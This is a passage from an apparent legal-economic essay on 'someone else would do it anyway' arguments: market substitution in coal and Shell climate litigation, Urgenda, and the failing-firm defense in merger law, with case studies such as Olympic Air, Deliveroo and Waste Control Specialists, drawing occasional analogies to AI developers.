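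*Rethinking the Saunders braking case* (Wright, 2025), an email to other scholars, points out that the court held there was too little evidence that the brakes were defective. The plaintiff therefore lost for lack of proof that the company had done anything wrong, and the company didn't need the excuse that the driver never braked. Lawyers have treated the case as an example of a court accepting that excuse, and Wright admits that he had made the same mistake.

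If the brakes had been defective, Wright would say that the company caused the accident and that the driver's failure to press the pedal did not. As he puts it, "You cannot cause the failure of an already failed causal process." He contrasts this with a fatal crash in Florida for which a jury held both Tesla and the driver liable in 2025. The driver had bent down to look for a dropped phone, and Tesla's design let him override the automatic braking by pressing the accelerator. Wright thinks the jury was right, because Tesla's failure and the driver's took effect together.

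### Coal that other mines would have supplied

Fossil fuel companies argue that if they don't supply a product, somebody else will, which is much closer to the claim AI developers make. Economists call it market substitution when one supplier withholds a product and another supplier's product replaces it.

In 2010 the US Bureau of Land Management was deciding whether to lease four tracts of federal coal in Wyoming's Powder River Basin. The coal would keep one existing mine running for about four more years and another for about nine. Together the mines produced 230 million tons a year, about a fifth of the country's coal. Burning that much released about 382 million tons of carbon dioxide, roughly 6 percent of national emissions in 2008.

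Federal law required the bureau to compare leasing the tracts with not leasing them. The bureau concluded that emissions would be the same either way, because other mines would supply the same amount of coal if it didn't lease the tracts. Federal agencies had often made this argument, known as "perfect substitution", according to E&E News' *Feds on notice as court smacks down climate review for coal*.

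The bureau relied on official forecasts that demand for electricity would grow and that coal would remain its largest source. Two environmental groups, WildEarth Guardians and the Sierra Club, objected that replacement coal would cost more, which would help cleaner sources of electricity compete. They supplied no evidence for this, and when they sued, the burden of proof was on them. The court could overturn the bureau's decision only if it was "arbitrary and capricious", a standard that strongly favours the agency.

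In *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (2017), the challengers defeated the bureau's argument that other mines would replace any coal left unmined. Judge Briscoe found that the bureau had no data on how quickly other mines could make up the shortfall or what their coal would cost. The bureau itself had written that replacement coal would be more expensive, and one of the forecasts it relied on included a scenario in which coal cost 52 percent more in 2030 and Americans used 16 percent less of it. The bureau had in effect assumed that people would buy the same amount of coal at any price, which Briscoe called irrational. On appeal, the state of Wyoming argued that the replacement coal would come from the same basin and cost no more, but the bureau had never claimed this and had pointed to mines elsewhere.

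Even a small shortfall in replacement coal would have mattered at this scale. If other mines had replaced 80 percent of the coal, 46 million tons a year would have stayed in the ground. That would have avoided about 76 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, minus the emissions from whatever people used instead.

The ruling had limited effects because the court was reviewing an official decision rather than hearing a tort case. The judges asked whether the bureau had reasoned properly, not whether the leases would do wrongful harm. They didn't require the bureau to use a market model, although the government had a suitable one. They told it to redo its study but left the leases in force, and companies had already started mining under three of them. The bureau could still choose to lease the land after making a sound comparison. A similar challenge would be harder to win now, since the US Supreme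 Court told judges in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) to defer more to agencies' environmental studies.

An Australian judge, Brian Preston, considered the same argument in *Gloucester Resources v. Minister for Planning*. Gloucester Resources wanted to open a coal mine at Rocky Hill in New South Wales, and the state's planning authority had refused. In a talk for lawyers, *Gloucester Resources Limited v Minister for Planning*, Walker (2019) stresses that this was a planning appeal on the merits. Preston had to decide for himself whether the mine should go ahead, rather than award compensation or check an official's reasoning.

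The mine and the use of its coal would have released about 38 million tonnes of greenhouse gases. Most of the coal was coking coal, which steelmakers use. The company's economist, Brian Fisher, argued that if Australian mines didn't meet the demand, investors would develop mines in countries such as India and Indonesia. He added that these replacements would be worse, because Australian mines had some of the highest environmental standards in the world and steelmakers needed less of their coal because it was purer.

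Preston found that nobody had shown how much coal other countries would supply or at what price. India already taxed coal and was tightening its pollution rules, so he would not assume that its government would approve a new mine because Australia had refused one. India might follow Australia's example instead. He also rejected the argument in principle, because an unacceptable impact does not become acceptable when a hypothetical project might cause it too. This principle is a reason not to take part in the harm, but it doesn't show that refusing would reduce it.

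Preston's findings are hard to reconcile. When the company argued that the world needed its coal for steel, he replied that other Australian mines could meet the demand, and he named thirteen with coal of similar quality. But if those mines would have dug more coal to replace Rocky Hill's, refusing Rocky Hill prevented much less than 38 million tonnes of emissions. The two findings are consistent only if the other mines would have produced the same amount whether or not Rocky Hill opened.

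The outcome didn't depend on this, because Preston would have refused the mine for its effects on the landscape and local community alone. His climate reasoning was still influential. Environmental Law Australia's *Gloucester Resources case* reports that the state's planning commission used similar reasoning when it rejected the large Bylong coal project in September 2019.

### When every country can say the same

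In December 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled on arguments of this kind from a government. Urgenda, an environmental foundation, had sued for an order requiring the Netherlands to cut its emissions to at least 25 percent below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. This was a civil claim rather than a review of a particular official decision, and it relied on both the duty of care in Dutch tort law and human rights. The Supreme Court decided the case on the rights to life and to private and family life.

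The state pointed out that Dutch emissions were a tiny part of the world's. This argument is about size rather than replacement, because if other countries carry on as before, a Dutch cut of ten million tonnes still lowers the world's emissions by ten million tonnes. The Supreme Court replied that "no reduction is negligible", because the world can release only a limited amount of carbon to keep warming within a given limit.

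The state also made two arguments that did involve replacement. The first was that companies would move production to countries with weaker rules. The second concerned the European Union's emissions trading system, which limits the emissions of the companies it covers by issuing a fixed number of tradable permits. If Dutch power stations need fewer permits, companies elsewhere can buy the spare ones and emit more. The state called this the "waterbed effect", because pushing a waterbed down in one place makes it rise in another.

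An appeal court had already rejected both arguments. It found that the state had not substantiated the risk that companies would move. On the waterbed effect, it said that nobody could assume other countries would do less than the Netherlands, which was far behind Germany, Britain, Denmark, Sweden and France. This is a good answer to a claim about governments, but it is weaker against a claim about permits, because if the total is fixed, a foreign company can buy a spare permit and use it, however ambitious its government is.

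The Supreme Court was more concerned with the consequences of accepting such defenses, because every country could avoid doing its part by pointing to the others. If no country could use the defense, courts could hold each one to its share, giving the best chance that all of them would contribute. The appeal court had added that Urgenda could not bring every other state before a Dutch court.

This is close to the reasoning in *Kingston*, where the court would not let a wrongdoer escape liability by pointing to a second fire that someone else had probably set. The Supreme Court also drew on a rule of international law under which states that pollute the same river each answer for their own conduct, much as the 26 mill owners did in New York. The argument is strong as a case for what the rule should be for everyone, but weaker as a prediction of what other countries will do, because the order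 bound only the Netherlands.

### Oil that Shell bought and resold

The substitution argument had more success in a tort case that the environmental group Milieudefensie and others brought against Shell. In 2021 a Dutch district court ordered the company to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 45 percent from their 2019 level by the end of 2030. According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, the main question on appeal was whether an unwritten duty of care in Dutch tort law required such a cut.

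In *Shell Plc v Milieudefensie* (2024), The Hague Court of Appeal overturned an order requiring Shell to cut its emissions. The judges agreed that Shell had a duty to help prevent dangerous climate change, but they found no scientific consensus on how much a particular oil company had to cut. That was enough to dismiss the claim about emissions from the products Shell sold. As an additional reason, they accepted Shell's argument that the order would not reduce the world's emissions.

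Shell had produced only about a third of the oil and gas behind these emissions, and had bought the rest from other companies and resold it. The district court had let Shell choose how to reduce them, so Shell could comply by reselling less. Shell argued that the producers would then sell the same fuel through another trader, and that the same customers would burn it.

Shell supported this claim with reports by Richard Druce of the consultancy NERA. Druce had studied the 2001 bankruptcy of Enron, a large oil and gas trader, and found that it affected the market for immediate delivery of oil for only a few months. He inferred that other traders had taken over Enron's business in that time and would take over Shell's as well.

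Milieudefensie replied that Enron had been little more than a middleman, earning about $1 a barrel, whereas Shell had earned about $86. It also argued that nobody could quickly replace Shell's trading arm, which had its own tankers, refineries and storage and lent money to producers. The judges found the comparison invalid because the $86 also had to cover the cost of finding and producing oil. They added that the order would not stop the trading arm from providing its ships and storage to whoever sold the fuel instead.

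Milieudefensie's experts, Erickson and Green, cited research finding that if the United States stopped issuing new licences to extract fossil fuels, world consumption would fall by 20 to 60 barrels for every 100 barrels of lost American production. Other producers would replace the remaining 40 to 80. The judges thought this research didn't help Milieudefensie, because it dealt with production across a whole country rather than sales by one company. They reasoned that other companies can make up for lost sales more easily than for lost production.

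Under Dutch law, a claimant must have a sufficient interest in an order, and judges test this by comparing what would happen with and without the order. This resembles the but-for test, applied to the order instead of the harm. The Hague Court of Appeal held that Milieudefensie had no sufficient interest in an order forcing Shell to sell less, because it had not shown that this would make a difference.

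The judges treated Shell's own oil and gas fields differently. They found it plausible that the world would have to limit the supply of fossil fuels as well as the demand. They also accepted that new fields can slow the move to cleaner energy, because investors who have already paid for expensive equipment want to use it as long as possible and can sell the fuel cheaply. Shell's planned investments in new fields might therefore conflict with its duty of care, but the judges did not have to decide that. Milieudefensie appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court in 2025.

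### Why Shell's argument did better

The cases differed mainly in what someone else would have had to do. The oil that Shell resold was already out of the ground, so replacing Shell only took another trader. Replacing the coal from the Wyoming mines meant digging coal somewhere else, probably at a higher cost, and customers use less coal when the price rises. It is therefore much easier to believe that a reseller would be completely replaced than that a producer would be. A company that sells access to another developer's AI model resembles Shell's traders, while a company that trains a new model is more like a coal producer.

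Shell also had better evidence than the Bureau of Land Management. Druce could point to a large trader that had disappeared and estimate how long the market took to adjust. The Bureau had only demand forecasts, which could not show what would happen if a fifth of the country's coal supply disappeared. It also claimed more than it needed to by saying that the leases made no difference at all, which any effect on price would disprove. If it had used price data to estimate that other mines would replace most of the coal, the judges would probably have deferred to it, since they do not choose between competing expert estimates.

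But one bankruptcy is weak evidence, and might not have been enough if Shell had carried the burden of proof. The burden mattered most clearly when the courts considered whether others would copy an act of restraint. Preston thought that developing countries might follow Australia's lead, while the judges in The Hague dismissed as too speculative the idea that an order against Shell would influence other investors. Neither court had much evidence about how others would respond, which counted against the company that wanted to open a mine in New South Wales and against the campaigners who wanted an order in The Hague.

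## The failing-firm defense in merger law

In many countries, companies have to notify a competition authority of a large merger before they complete it, and the authority can try to stop the deal if it would harm competition. To isolate the merger's effect, the authority compares what it expects to happen with the deal to what it expects without it. Suppose an island has two ferry companies, Alder and Birch, and Alder wants to buy Birch. The merger would remove passengers' only alternative to Alder if Birch would otherwise keep sailing. But if Birch is about to close and sell its boats abroad, passengers will be left with only Alder either way, so the merger doesn't make them worse off.

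That second possibility is the basis of the failing-firm defense, the argument that a merger does no harm because the firm being bought would leave the market anyway. This argument is an inevitability claim, and both sides of the deal have a reason to exaggerate it. Alder would pay well to be the island's only ferry company, and Birch's owners would receive the money.

### From a shoe company to two newspapers

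A US appeals court had accepted an early version of the defense by 1917, according to *Possible Defenses*, a chapter in a legal reference work. But lawyers usually trace it to *International Shoe v. FTC*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1930. International Shoe had bought a rival shoemaker, W. H. McElwain, in 1921. Shoe prices had collapsed the year before, and McElwain owed about $15 million to sixty or seventy banks. Its factories could make nearly 40,000 pairs of shoes a day but were making only 6,000 or 7,000.

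The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce American merger law, ordered International to give up McElwain. The Supreme Court overturned the order. It found that the two companies had hardly competed, because they sold different kinds of shoes to different customers. It also held that a competitor could lawfully buy a company that faced "the grave probability of a business failure" when nobody else wanted to buy it. The judges also mentioned the losses that a collapse would cause McElwain's shareholders and the towns where it had factories. Those losses are reasons to allow a rescue even if it reduces competition.

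Three judges dissented. Justice Harlan Stone pointed out that International had paid for McElwain with shares worth more than $9 million. He thought the FTC could reasonably have inferred that the business would have gone through receivership or reorganization and then kept competing. His objection has lasted because a company can run out of money while its factories and customers remain valuable to somebody.

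In *Citizen Publishing v. United States* (1969), the Supreme Court made the defense much harder to use. Tucson, Arizona, had two daily newspapers, the *Star* and the *Citizen*, and in 1940 the *Citizen* was losing money. The owners agreed to keep separate newsrooms but combine the rest of the business, set prices jointly and pool the profits. Those profits rose from under $30,000 in 1940 to more than $1.7 million in 1964. When the government sued, the newspapers argued that the *Citizen* had been failing when they made the agreement.

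The Court rejected the defense because the *Citizen*'s owners had not been planning to close the paper and had never tried to sell it to anyone else. Justice William Douglas wrote that a company using the defense must also show that it had little or no prospect of reorganization, and he put the burden of proof on whoever relied on it. Congress responded in 1970 by exempting some joint agreements between newspapers, but it left Douglas's conditions in place for other industries.

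### What the American agencies require

The FTC and the Department of Justice explain how they judge mergers in joint guidelines, which do not bind the courts. They issued the current guidelines in 2023, under President Biden. In February 2025 the FTC announced that its new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was keeping them. Brown (2026) reported in *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals* that the agency was using them for mergers involving AI companies. The US Department of Justice's *Rebuttal Evidence Showing That No Substantial Lessening of Competition Is Threatened* reproduces the section of the guidelines containing the failing-firm conditions, which come almost word for word from *Citizen Publishing*.

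The firm must face a grave probability of failure. The agencies look for evidence that it will be unable to meet its financial obligations in the near future. Losses or falling sales are not enough, because many companies lose money for years and still force rivals to keep prices down. Without this condition, a firm could use one bad year to justify selling itself to its largest competitor.

The prospects of reorganizing the firm must also be "dim or nonexistent". In the United States, Chapter 11 of the bankruptcy code lets a company keep operating while it renegotiates its debts under a court's supervision. Suppose a company earns $3 million a year before interest but owes $5 million in interest. It cannot pay its debts, but the business is sound, and if the lenders accept less, it can keep competing under new owners. The agencies therefore want to see that the firm made a genuine attempt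 to settle with its creditors. This stops owners from claiming that the business will close when only their own investment would be wiped out.

Finally, the proposed buyer must be the only one available. The agencies expect the firm to have tried in good faith, and failed, to attract reasonable offers from buyers who would pose less danger to competition. They count any offer above liquidation value as reasonable, where liquidation value is the most anyone would pay to use the assets outside the market. The firm has to look for such offers before it claims to be failing, and it cannot use the defense if it has turned one down.

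This condition prevents the most tempting abuse of the defense, which is simply selling to the highest bidder. That bidder is often the buyer who would do customers the most harm. A dominant competitor can usually outbid everyone else, because it is paying for the business and also for the chance to raise prices once the business is no longer a rival.

The agencies are even more suspicious when a healthy company claims that one of its divisions is failing, because the company can make the division look worse by assigning it costs that belong elsewhere. They want evidence that the division's cash flow stays negative under a realistic allocation of costs, and that the division doesn't make up for its losses in other ways, such as by helping to sell the company's other products. They don't rely solely on management plans, which executives could have written to support the claim. The company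 must also have looked for other buyers.

### A claim that fails on the last requirement

Suppose Birch has $2 million in cash and loses $250,000 a month. In four months it will have $1 million left and must repay a $12 million bank loan. It cannot repay the loan, so it meets the first requirement.

Birch then asks the bank for more time and approaches several investors, and all of them refuse. Even if a court cancelled the whole loan, the company could not survive in its present form, because it takes in $10 million a year in fares and spends $13 million running the boats. The company therefore meets the second requirement too.

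Alder offers $11 million for Birch. Cedar, which runs ferries on the mainland, offers $7 million and would keep Birch's boats on the island route. Cedar has its own repair yard and booking staff, so it could run the boats for $9 million a year and make a small profit. The best offer from anyone who would use the boats elsewhere is $5 million. Birch's board rejects Cedar's bid as too low and agrees to sell to Alder.

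The defense fails because Cedar's bid is $2 million above liquidation value. If the authority blocks the sale to Alder, the best remaining choices for Birch's directors are $7 million from Cedar and $5 million from abroad, and they will probably take the $7 million. They may object that they would never have sold to Cedar, but they turned Cedar down while they had $11 million on offer from Alder, and refusing one offer while hoping for a better one is poor evidence that someone would refuse it without that hope.

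This result costs the bank money, because it recovers $4 million less from a sale to Cedar. But suppose Alder, once it had the route to itself, could charge $2 more for each of the two million ferry trips that islanders make every year. Passengers would then lose $4 million every year, while the bank would gain that amount only once. If Cedar had offered only $4 million, Birch could have rejected the bid and still used the defense, provided it had searched properly for other buyers.

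### What would happen to the boats

The European Commission's 2004 guidelines have a similar purpose. PYMNTS's *Time to Bid Farewell to the Failing Firm Defense?* quotes their basic requirement, that the harm to competition "cannot be said to be caused by the merger". Compass Lexecon (2026), an economic consultancy, lists three conditions, which came from a case about German potash producers. The conditions are that financial difficulties would soon force the firm out of the market unless another company took it over, that no available purchase would harm competition less, and that without the merger the firm's assets would inevitably leave the market.

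American guidelines have no separate condition about the assets, though they describe the defense as applying only when those assets would soon stop playing a competitive role. The condition matters because a failed company's assets can stay in the market. If Birch goes bankrupt and a liquidator sells its boats to Cedar, passengers still have a choice. Countries have also differed over how certain it must be that the assets would leave. In a 1996 OECD discussion, Australia explained that it and New Zealand presumed a merger to be harmless if blocking it would probably make the firm fail and its productive resources were likely to leave the market. That is a lower standard than the European one, which requires that the assets would "inevitably" leave.

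On December 7, 2026, the European Commission adopted new guidelines for mergers notified from January 1, 2027 (The Brussels Times, *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats*, 2026). The draft it released for consultation in April (*Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE sulle concentrazioni fra imprese*, 2026) kept the three conditions but changed two of them. Under the draft, a firm would have to rule out reorganization and outside funding as well as other buyers, which brings the European test closer to the American one. The draft also widened the last condition, so that a firm could meet it by showing that its assets would leave the market or stop playing a competitive role, or that the buyer would gain its market share anyway.

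The draft also distinguishes between whether the merger caused the harm and whether the companies could have done something better. The Commission is asking the second question when it looks for less harmful alternatives. A firm might prove that it would close if the authority blocked the merger, and still lose because it had passed up a buyer who would have kept it competing. The but-for test doesn't consider what the defendant could have arranged instead.

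Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has an "exiting firm" test. Under the CMA's 2021 guidelines, as described by the law firm DLA Piper (2024), the firm must have been likely to leave the market without the merger, "through failure or otherwise", and there must have been no other buyer for it or its assets that would have harmed competition less. The CMA issued a new edition, *Merger Assessment Guidelines* (2026), this September.

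The words "or otherwise" extend the 2021 test to businesses that are not in financial trouble. Clifford Chance's *CMA clears acquisition of sugar business* (2024) quotes the CMA's example of a firm that leaves because its corporate strategy has changed. This makes sense, because passengers lose a ferry whether its owner goes bankrupt or chooses to stop running it. But an owner can announce a change of strategy much more easily than it can fake an unpaid loan. The Commission's draft is stricter about divisions of larger companies, and requires evidence that the closure is more than a management decision to drop an underperforming business.

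In Britain, the standard of proof can also change during a single review. The 2021 test requires exit to be likely, but when the CMA cleared the purchase of the DNA-testing company Cellmark in 2024 after a first-stage review, it found that exit was "inevitable". A probable closure is not enough at that stage, because the CMA generally has to open a full investigation if there is a realistic prospect of harm.

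Travers Smith, another law firm, explains that until 2021 the CMA also compared the effect of the firm's exit with the effect of the merger. For example, suppose an island has three ferry companies, with 50, 30 and 20 percent of the passengers, and the smallest is about to close. If it closes and its passengers divide in proportion to the other companies' shares, the largest company ends up with 62.5 percent. If the largest company buys it and keeps its passengers, it ends up with 70 percent. The merger concentrates the market more than the closure would, but it also keeps more boats in service. Either effect could matter more to passengers.

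Some respondents to the CMA's consultation welcomed the end of this separate step. The CMA's *MAGs Summary of consultation responses* records 23 responses, mostly from the lawyers and economists who advise merging companies, and none from consumer organisations.

### Why the merging firms have to prove it

All three authorities put the burden of proof on the merging firms. According to *Class 7 reading guidance* (2026), a set of notes for an American antitrust course, the government first presents evidence that the merger is likely to harm competition, and the firms then respond with the failing-firm defense.

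In tort law, a defendant often carries a similar burden partly because it has already done something wrong. Merging companies usually haven't, so merger law needs a different justification. One justification is that the companies have better access to the facts. The European Commission notes in its draft that the companies typically hold the information about a firm's finances and viability. Birch knows which investors it approached and what they replied. To disprove the claim, an authority would have to show that a willing buyer existed, perhaps one Birch had never contacted.

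The companies also gain if the authority believes them, so the authority has reason to prefer evidence that they did not create to support their case. In its draft, the Commission gives more weight to internal documents written close to the events, especially when they go against the company's interests. It gives little weight to documents helpful to the company that were written around the time of the merger's announcement or later. A board paper from two years ago that discusses closing the ferry route is therefore better evidence than a gloomy forecast that Birch commissioned last month.

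Under the same draft, companies cannot rely on a decline they cause themselves. If Birch stops maintaining its boats because it expects Alder to buy them, the Commission will not count the resulting loss of passengers as part of what would have happened without the merger. Otherwise a company could cause the failure it predicted and then use it as a defense.

### Firms that are weak but not failing

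A company that cannot meet these conditions may still argue that it has become too weak to matter as a competitor. American lawyers call this the "flailing firm" argument and base it on *United States v. General Dynamics* (1974). General Dynamics controlled two coal companies, Freeman and United Electric, and the government challenged their combination because together they produced a large share of the coal in their region.

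The Supreme Court decided for General Dynamics by five votes to four. Power companies bought most of their coal under long-term contracts, so a mining company could compete for new business only with coal it had not already promised. United Electric had little of that coal left, so its past production overstated how much it could compete in future, whoever owned it.

The Court distinguished this from the failing-firm defense. United Electric was profitable and in no danger of closing, and it did not have to show that it had looked for another buyer. It had undermined the government's evidence that the merger would do harm. In American merger cases, the government keeps the burden of proving that harm, so a company making a flailing-firm argument has less to prove than one that claims to be failing.

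The argument also does less to justify a merger. If the smallest of the three ferry companies will shrink from 20 percent of the passengers to 5 percent as its boats wear out, the merger removes a competitor with 5 percent of the market rather than 20. But it still removes a competitor, and a court may think that even a small one restrains prices. The company may also be able to recover, since new managers, a loan or a different buyer could allow it to replace its boats, whereas United Electric could not replenish the coal in its mines.

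The American agencies are reluctant to accept such arguments. Under the 2023 guidelines, a firm's poor or weakening position is no defense unless the firm meets the failing-firm conditions. Courts can be more receptive, since *General Dynamics* is still good law, and some practitioners find such arguments more promising than the failing-firm defense. *Epic Fail* (Fishkin, Rafkin and Kuykendall, 2020) advises companies to focus on showing that their merger would not reduce competition, rather than on proving that one of them is failing.

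### Is the test too strict?

Critics object that authorities may destroy the businesses they are trying to keep in competition. Project DISCO's *Antitrust in 60 Seconds* reports a widespread view that selling a failing business is often better than letting it leave the market. If Cedar did not exist and Birch had approached only two buyers, an authority might reject the defense because the search was too narrow. Birch would then close, its boats would go abroad, and passengers would have only Alder and fewer sailings. A longer search also does damage, because crews and customers start to leave once they hear that a company is in trouble.

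Authorities have rarely accepted the defense. By Compass Lexecon's count, the European Commission has accepted it three times since the potash case, and only twice since it issued its 2004 guidelines. In 2020 the CMA called its conditions "stringent" and said relatively few cases had met them. But these figures are weaker evidence of excessive strictness than they seem, because very few companies have needed the defense. The Commission has approved more than 99 percent of the mergers it reviewed in the past ten years, 95 percent of them without conditions.

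Supporters of the strict test reply that wrongly accepting the defense can do lasting damage. Once Alder has absorbed Birch's boats, crew and customers, an authority would struggle to recreate a second ferry company. In its 1984 guidelines, quoted in *The failing firm defense is an absolute defense*, the Justice Department similarly explained that it read the conditions strictly because the defense could "immunize significantly anticompetitive mergers". A strict test also gives owners a reason to search for other buyers, since they cannot count on selling to the competitor that offers the most.

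This policy is hardest to maintain in a recession, when many companies that would recover if they survived run short of money at once. Fishkin and colleagues, writing during the COVID-19 pandemic, describe the agencies' fear that relaxing the rules for a temporary shock would do harm that outlasts it. That is a good reason to refuse a merger if the firm can borrow enough to last until demand returns, but a poor one if nobody will lend and the firm will fail before the recovery.

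There is some evidence from Britain on the effects of a looser test. Paul, Weiss' *The Growing Acceptance of the Failing Firm Defence in UK Merger Control* (2026) finds that the CMA has been accepting the defense more often, and suggests that the CMA's simpler 2021 test may be one reason. Another, it suggests, is that the economy may have put more companies in real distress. The rising acceptance rate doesn't show whether the CMA is now saving businesses it would once have let die or approving mergers it should have stopped. Finding out would require tracking what happened to the companies after each decision.

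## Failing-firm claims tested in real cases, and what happened afterwards

The records on a few companies are good enough to compare predictions about them with what happened next. In three cases, a Greek airline, a British food-delivery company and a radioactive-waste site in Texas, someone argued that the business would soon go out of business without a particular buyer or investor. In two others, an American airline and a maker of robot vacuum cleaners lost their buyers in January 2024 and later went bankrupt.

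### Olympic Air

In 2009 the investment group Marfin bought the name, airport slots and licences of Greece's old state airline, which was being wound up. Its new airline, Olympic Air, started flying at the end of September. Less than five months later, Marfin and the main owners of Aegean Airlines, Olympic Air's largest domestic rival, agreed to merge the two airlines. The owners told the European Commission that Olympic would keep losing money even if it cut its fleet and dropped routes, so it would soon have to close without the merger. They did not formally raise the failing-firm defense, according to the Commission's *Opinion of the Advisory Committee on Mergers* (2011), but the Commission tested their argument against the defense's conditions.

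The European Commission blocked the merger of Aegean and Olympic in January 2011, having found that passengers would lose a choice of airline on nine domestic routes. Parts of its decision, *Case No COMP/M.5830* (2011), remain confidential. The Commission attributed Olympic's €61.1 million loss in the first half of 2010 to start-up costs, a price war with Aegean and a bad economy. It found that Olympic's results had improved almost continuously, although it admitted that Greek airlines always do better in summer.

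Marfin also had €570 million in cash, enough to cover losses at that rate for more than four years. It had never put a company it owned into bankruptcy, and closing Olympic would have lost it money and damaged its reputation. The Commission collected more than 90,000 internal emails and found no sign in them that Marfin's managers were seriously worried about the airline. Six days before the merger agreement, a trade magazine published an interview in which Olympic's chief executive said that Greece had room for more than two airlines.

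The owners also failed to meet the other conditions. They would not name the investors Marfin had supposedly negotiated with. If Olympic closed, its brand and its rights to fly to certain countries would return to the Greek state, which could give them to other airlines.

The Commission was less convincing about who those other airlines would be. It expected small Greek companies such as Athens Airways to lease some of Olympic's planes, and it quoted Athens Airways' opinion that less harmful buyers would come forward. But when the merging companies offered concessions to help new competitors, the Commission dismissed Athens Airways as a serious entrant. The airline had stopped flying in September 2010 and was in financial difficulty, and the Greek aviation authority was about to recommend suspending its licence. A small airline might reasonably be more willing to take over a departed rival's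 routes than to compete with a large merged airline, but it would need money to do either.

Aegean tried again in 2013, this time proposing to buy Olympic outright. According to the European Commission's *Final Report of the Hearing Officer*, the Commission sent its objections in July, and Aegean offered to cap fares. Aegean did not argue that Olympic would close anyway until August 24. The Commission accepted this within seven weeks. It found that Olympic would more likely than not have to exit, that another buyer was unlikely to appear in the immediate future, and that the airline's assets would inevitably leave the market too.

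Olympic had never made a profit under Marfin, EU Reporter noted, and Marfin had stopped supporting it, according to Mondaq's *Commission Again Authorizes Acquisition on Failing Firm Grounds*. The Greek economy had also got much worse, which made both a recovery and a new buyer less likely.

The Commission's short-term forecast in 2011 was right, since Olympic flew for well over two more years, but its expectation that restructuring would improve the airline's results was wrong. Much of its evidence concerned whether Marfin *could* keep funding Olympic, when the outcome depended on whether it *would*. For example, the Commission cited Standard & Poor's figures showing that about 5 percent of companies with Marfin's credit rating go bankrupt within three years, but Marfin could give up on Olympic without going bankrupt. The Commission also considered Marfin's incentives and judged that they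 favoured keeping Olympic alive. Similarly, evidence that a rival AI company could release a model doesn't show that it would.

The owners were right that Olympic was in trouble but wrong about how soon it would fail. If they had said in 2010 that it would probably fail within four years, their forecast would have been better, but it would not have given them a defense, because the test is about the near future. The Commission's 2013 finding that Olympic would close without the merger was also a forecast. No one ever saw Olympic close, and the finding can't be checked because the merger was approved.

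The Commission also forecast in 2013 that no other airline was likely to enter the affected routes in the immediate future. Ryanair started domestic flights from Athens the following spring. This suggests that a thorough investigation can misjudge what other companies will do even a few months ahead. It doesn't show that Olympic could have survived, since a low-cost competitor would have made its position worse.

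### Deliveroo

In 2019 Amazon agreed to buy a 16 percent stake in Deliveroo, which delivers restaurant meals. Britain's CMA worried that the deal would make the two compete less, partly because Amazon might otherwise return to restaurant delivery in Britain. The CMA was still investigating when the country went into lockdown in March 2020 and many restaurants closed.

Deliveroo told the CMA that it would run out of money without Amazon's investment. The CMA provisionally agreed on April 17, less than four weeks into the lockdown. It said it was "clear" that Deliveroo could not meet its financial commitments without more money and would have to leave the market (CMA, 2020). It thought that only Amazon could realistically provide the money, and that customers would be worse off if Deliveroo disappeared than if the deal went ahead.

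The following month, the law firm Slaughter and May argued in *The failing firm defence during COVID-19* (2020) that the CMA was treating evidence of Deliveroo's failure differently from the evidence it used to predict future competition in fast-changing markets. Both kinds of evidence are used to predict what companies will do in conditions nobody has yet seen, so different standards are hard to justify.

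The CMA kept checking Deliveroo's finances after April and found that restaurant delivery had recovered much faster than expected. It dropped the failing-firm finding in its *Revised provisional findings report* (2020), published on June 24, less than ten weeks after first making it.

The CMA still approved the investment (CMA, *Amazon / Deliveroo merger inquiry*), but for a different reason. It had concluded that a stake of only 16 percent would do little to weaken competition between the two companies. Deliveroo went public in 2021, and the American delivery company DoorDash bought it in 2025.

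The CMA's April forecast may have been reasonable given what it knew. Deliveroo's income had collapsed, and nobody could say when restaurants would reopen or how many of their customers would order delivery. But the CMA was wrong to call the outcome clear when its evidence covered only a few weeks of an unprecedented event. Deliveroo's survival doesn't prove that it would have managed without Amazon's money, since Amazon did invest. The CMA's change of mind before it approved the deal is stronger evidence against the forecast. If the CMA had closed the case in April, its prediction would have become a final finding, and people would probably now cite Deliveroo as a company that a merger authority saved.

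### Waste Control Specialists

Waste Control Specialists runs a site in Texas for low-level radioactive waste, such as contaminated equipment from power stations and hospitals. According to Judge Robinson's *Opinion* (2017), the US Department of Justice sued to stop a competitor, Energy Solutions, from buying the company. The merger would have left only one company in the market for the more radioactive kinds of waste (Crowell & Moring, *Failing the Failing Firm Defense*).

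The companies argued that Waste Control Specialists was failing. Robinson accepted that there was some evidence for this, but rejected the defense because the companies had not shown that Energy Solutions was the only available buyer. The seller had run a short sale process in-house without a wide search. It had talked to another bidder, but Jones Day's *Antitrust Alert* (2017) reports that it ended those talks before signing with Energy Solutions. It then agreed to "no-shop" and "no-talk" terms, which stopped it from looking for other buyers or finding out what they might offer. It had also held out for what it considered fair value instead of accepting any offer above liquidation value.

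Buyers often ask for such terms because they don't want to spend months on a deal and then lose it to a higher bidder. But a seller that accepts these terms can no longer find out whether another buyer exists, so it cannot credibly claim that there isn't one.

The sale collapsed the day after the ruling. ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2017) reported that Valhi, the seller's parent company, disagreed with the decision but would not appeal. In January 2018, seven months later, Valhi sold the business to J.F. Lehman, a private equity firm that did not own a competing site, and the Texas site stayed open.

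This is the best example of a buyer appearing after an authority or court rejected the claim that there was no other buyer. It doesn't show whether J.F. Lehman would have made an offer when Energy Solutions did, or at what price. But if Robinson had accepted the defense, customers would have lost a competitor that another buyer was willing to keep in business.

A thorough search for another buyer can persuade the authorities even when the merger would combine the two largest competitors. In 2016 the largest medical practice in St. Cloud, Minnesota, wanted to buy the second largest, which was losing money and doctors. The FTC allowed it, partly because the failing practice had spent several years looking for another buyer, according to Jones Day, which worked on the deal. Fishkin and colleagues report that the FTC also made the buyer release doctors from non-compete agreements and offer some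 of them incentives to leave for other practices. FTC commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen voted for the settlement but thought the practice had not met the strict conditions of the failing-firm defense. Another group had been willing to take some, but not all, of its doctors.

### Spirit Airlines

In July 2022 JetBlue agreed to pay $3.8 billion for Spirit, a low-cost airline that had not made an annual profit since 2019. The Department of Justice sued to stop the merger. At trial, JetBlue and Spirit pointed to Spirit's financial troubles but did not raise the failing-firm defense. Judge William Young blocked the merger on January 16, 2024, and the airlines abandoned it that March.

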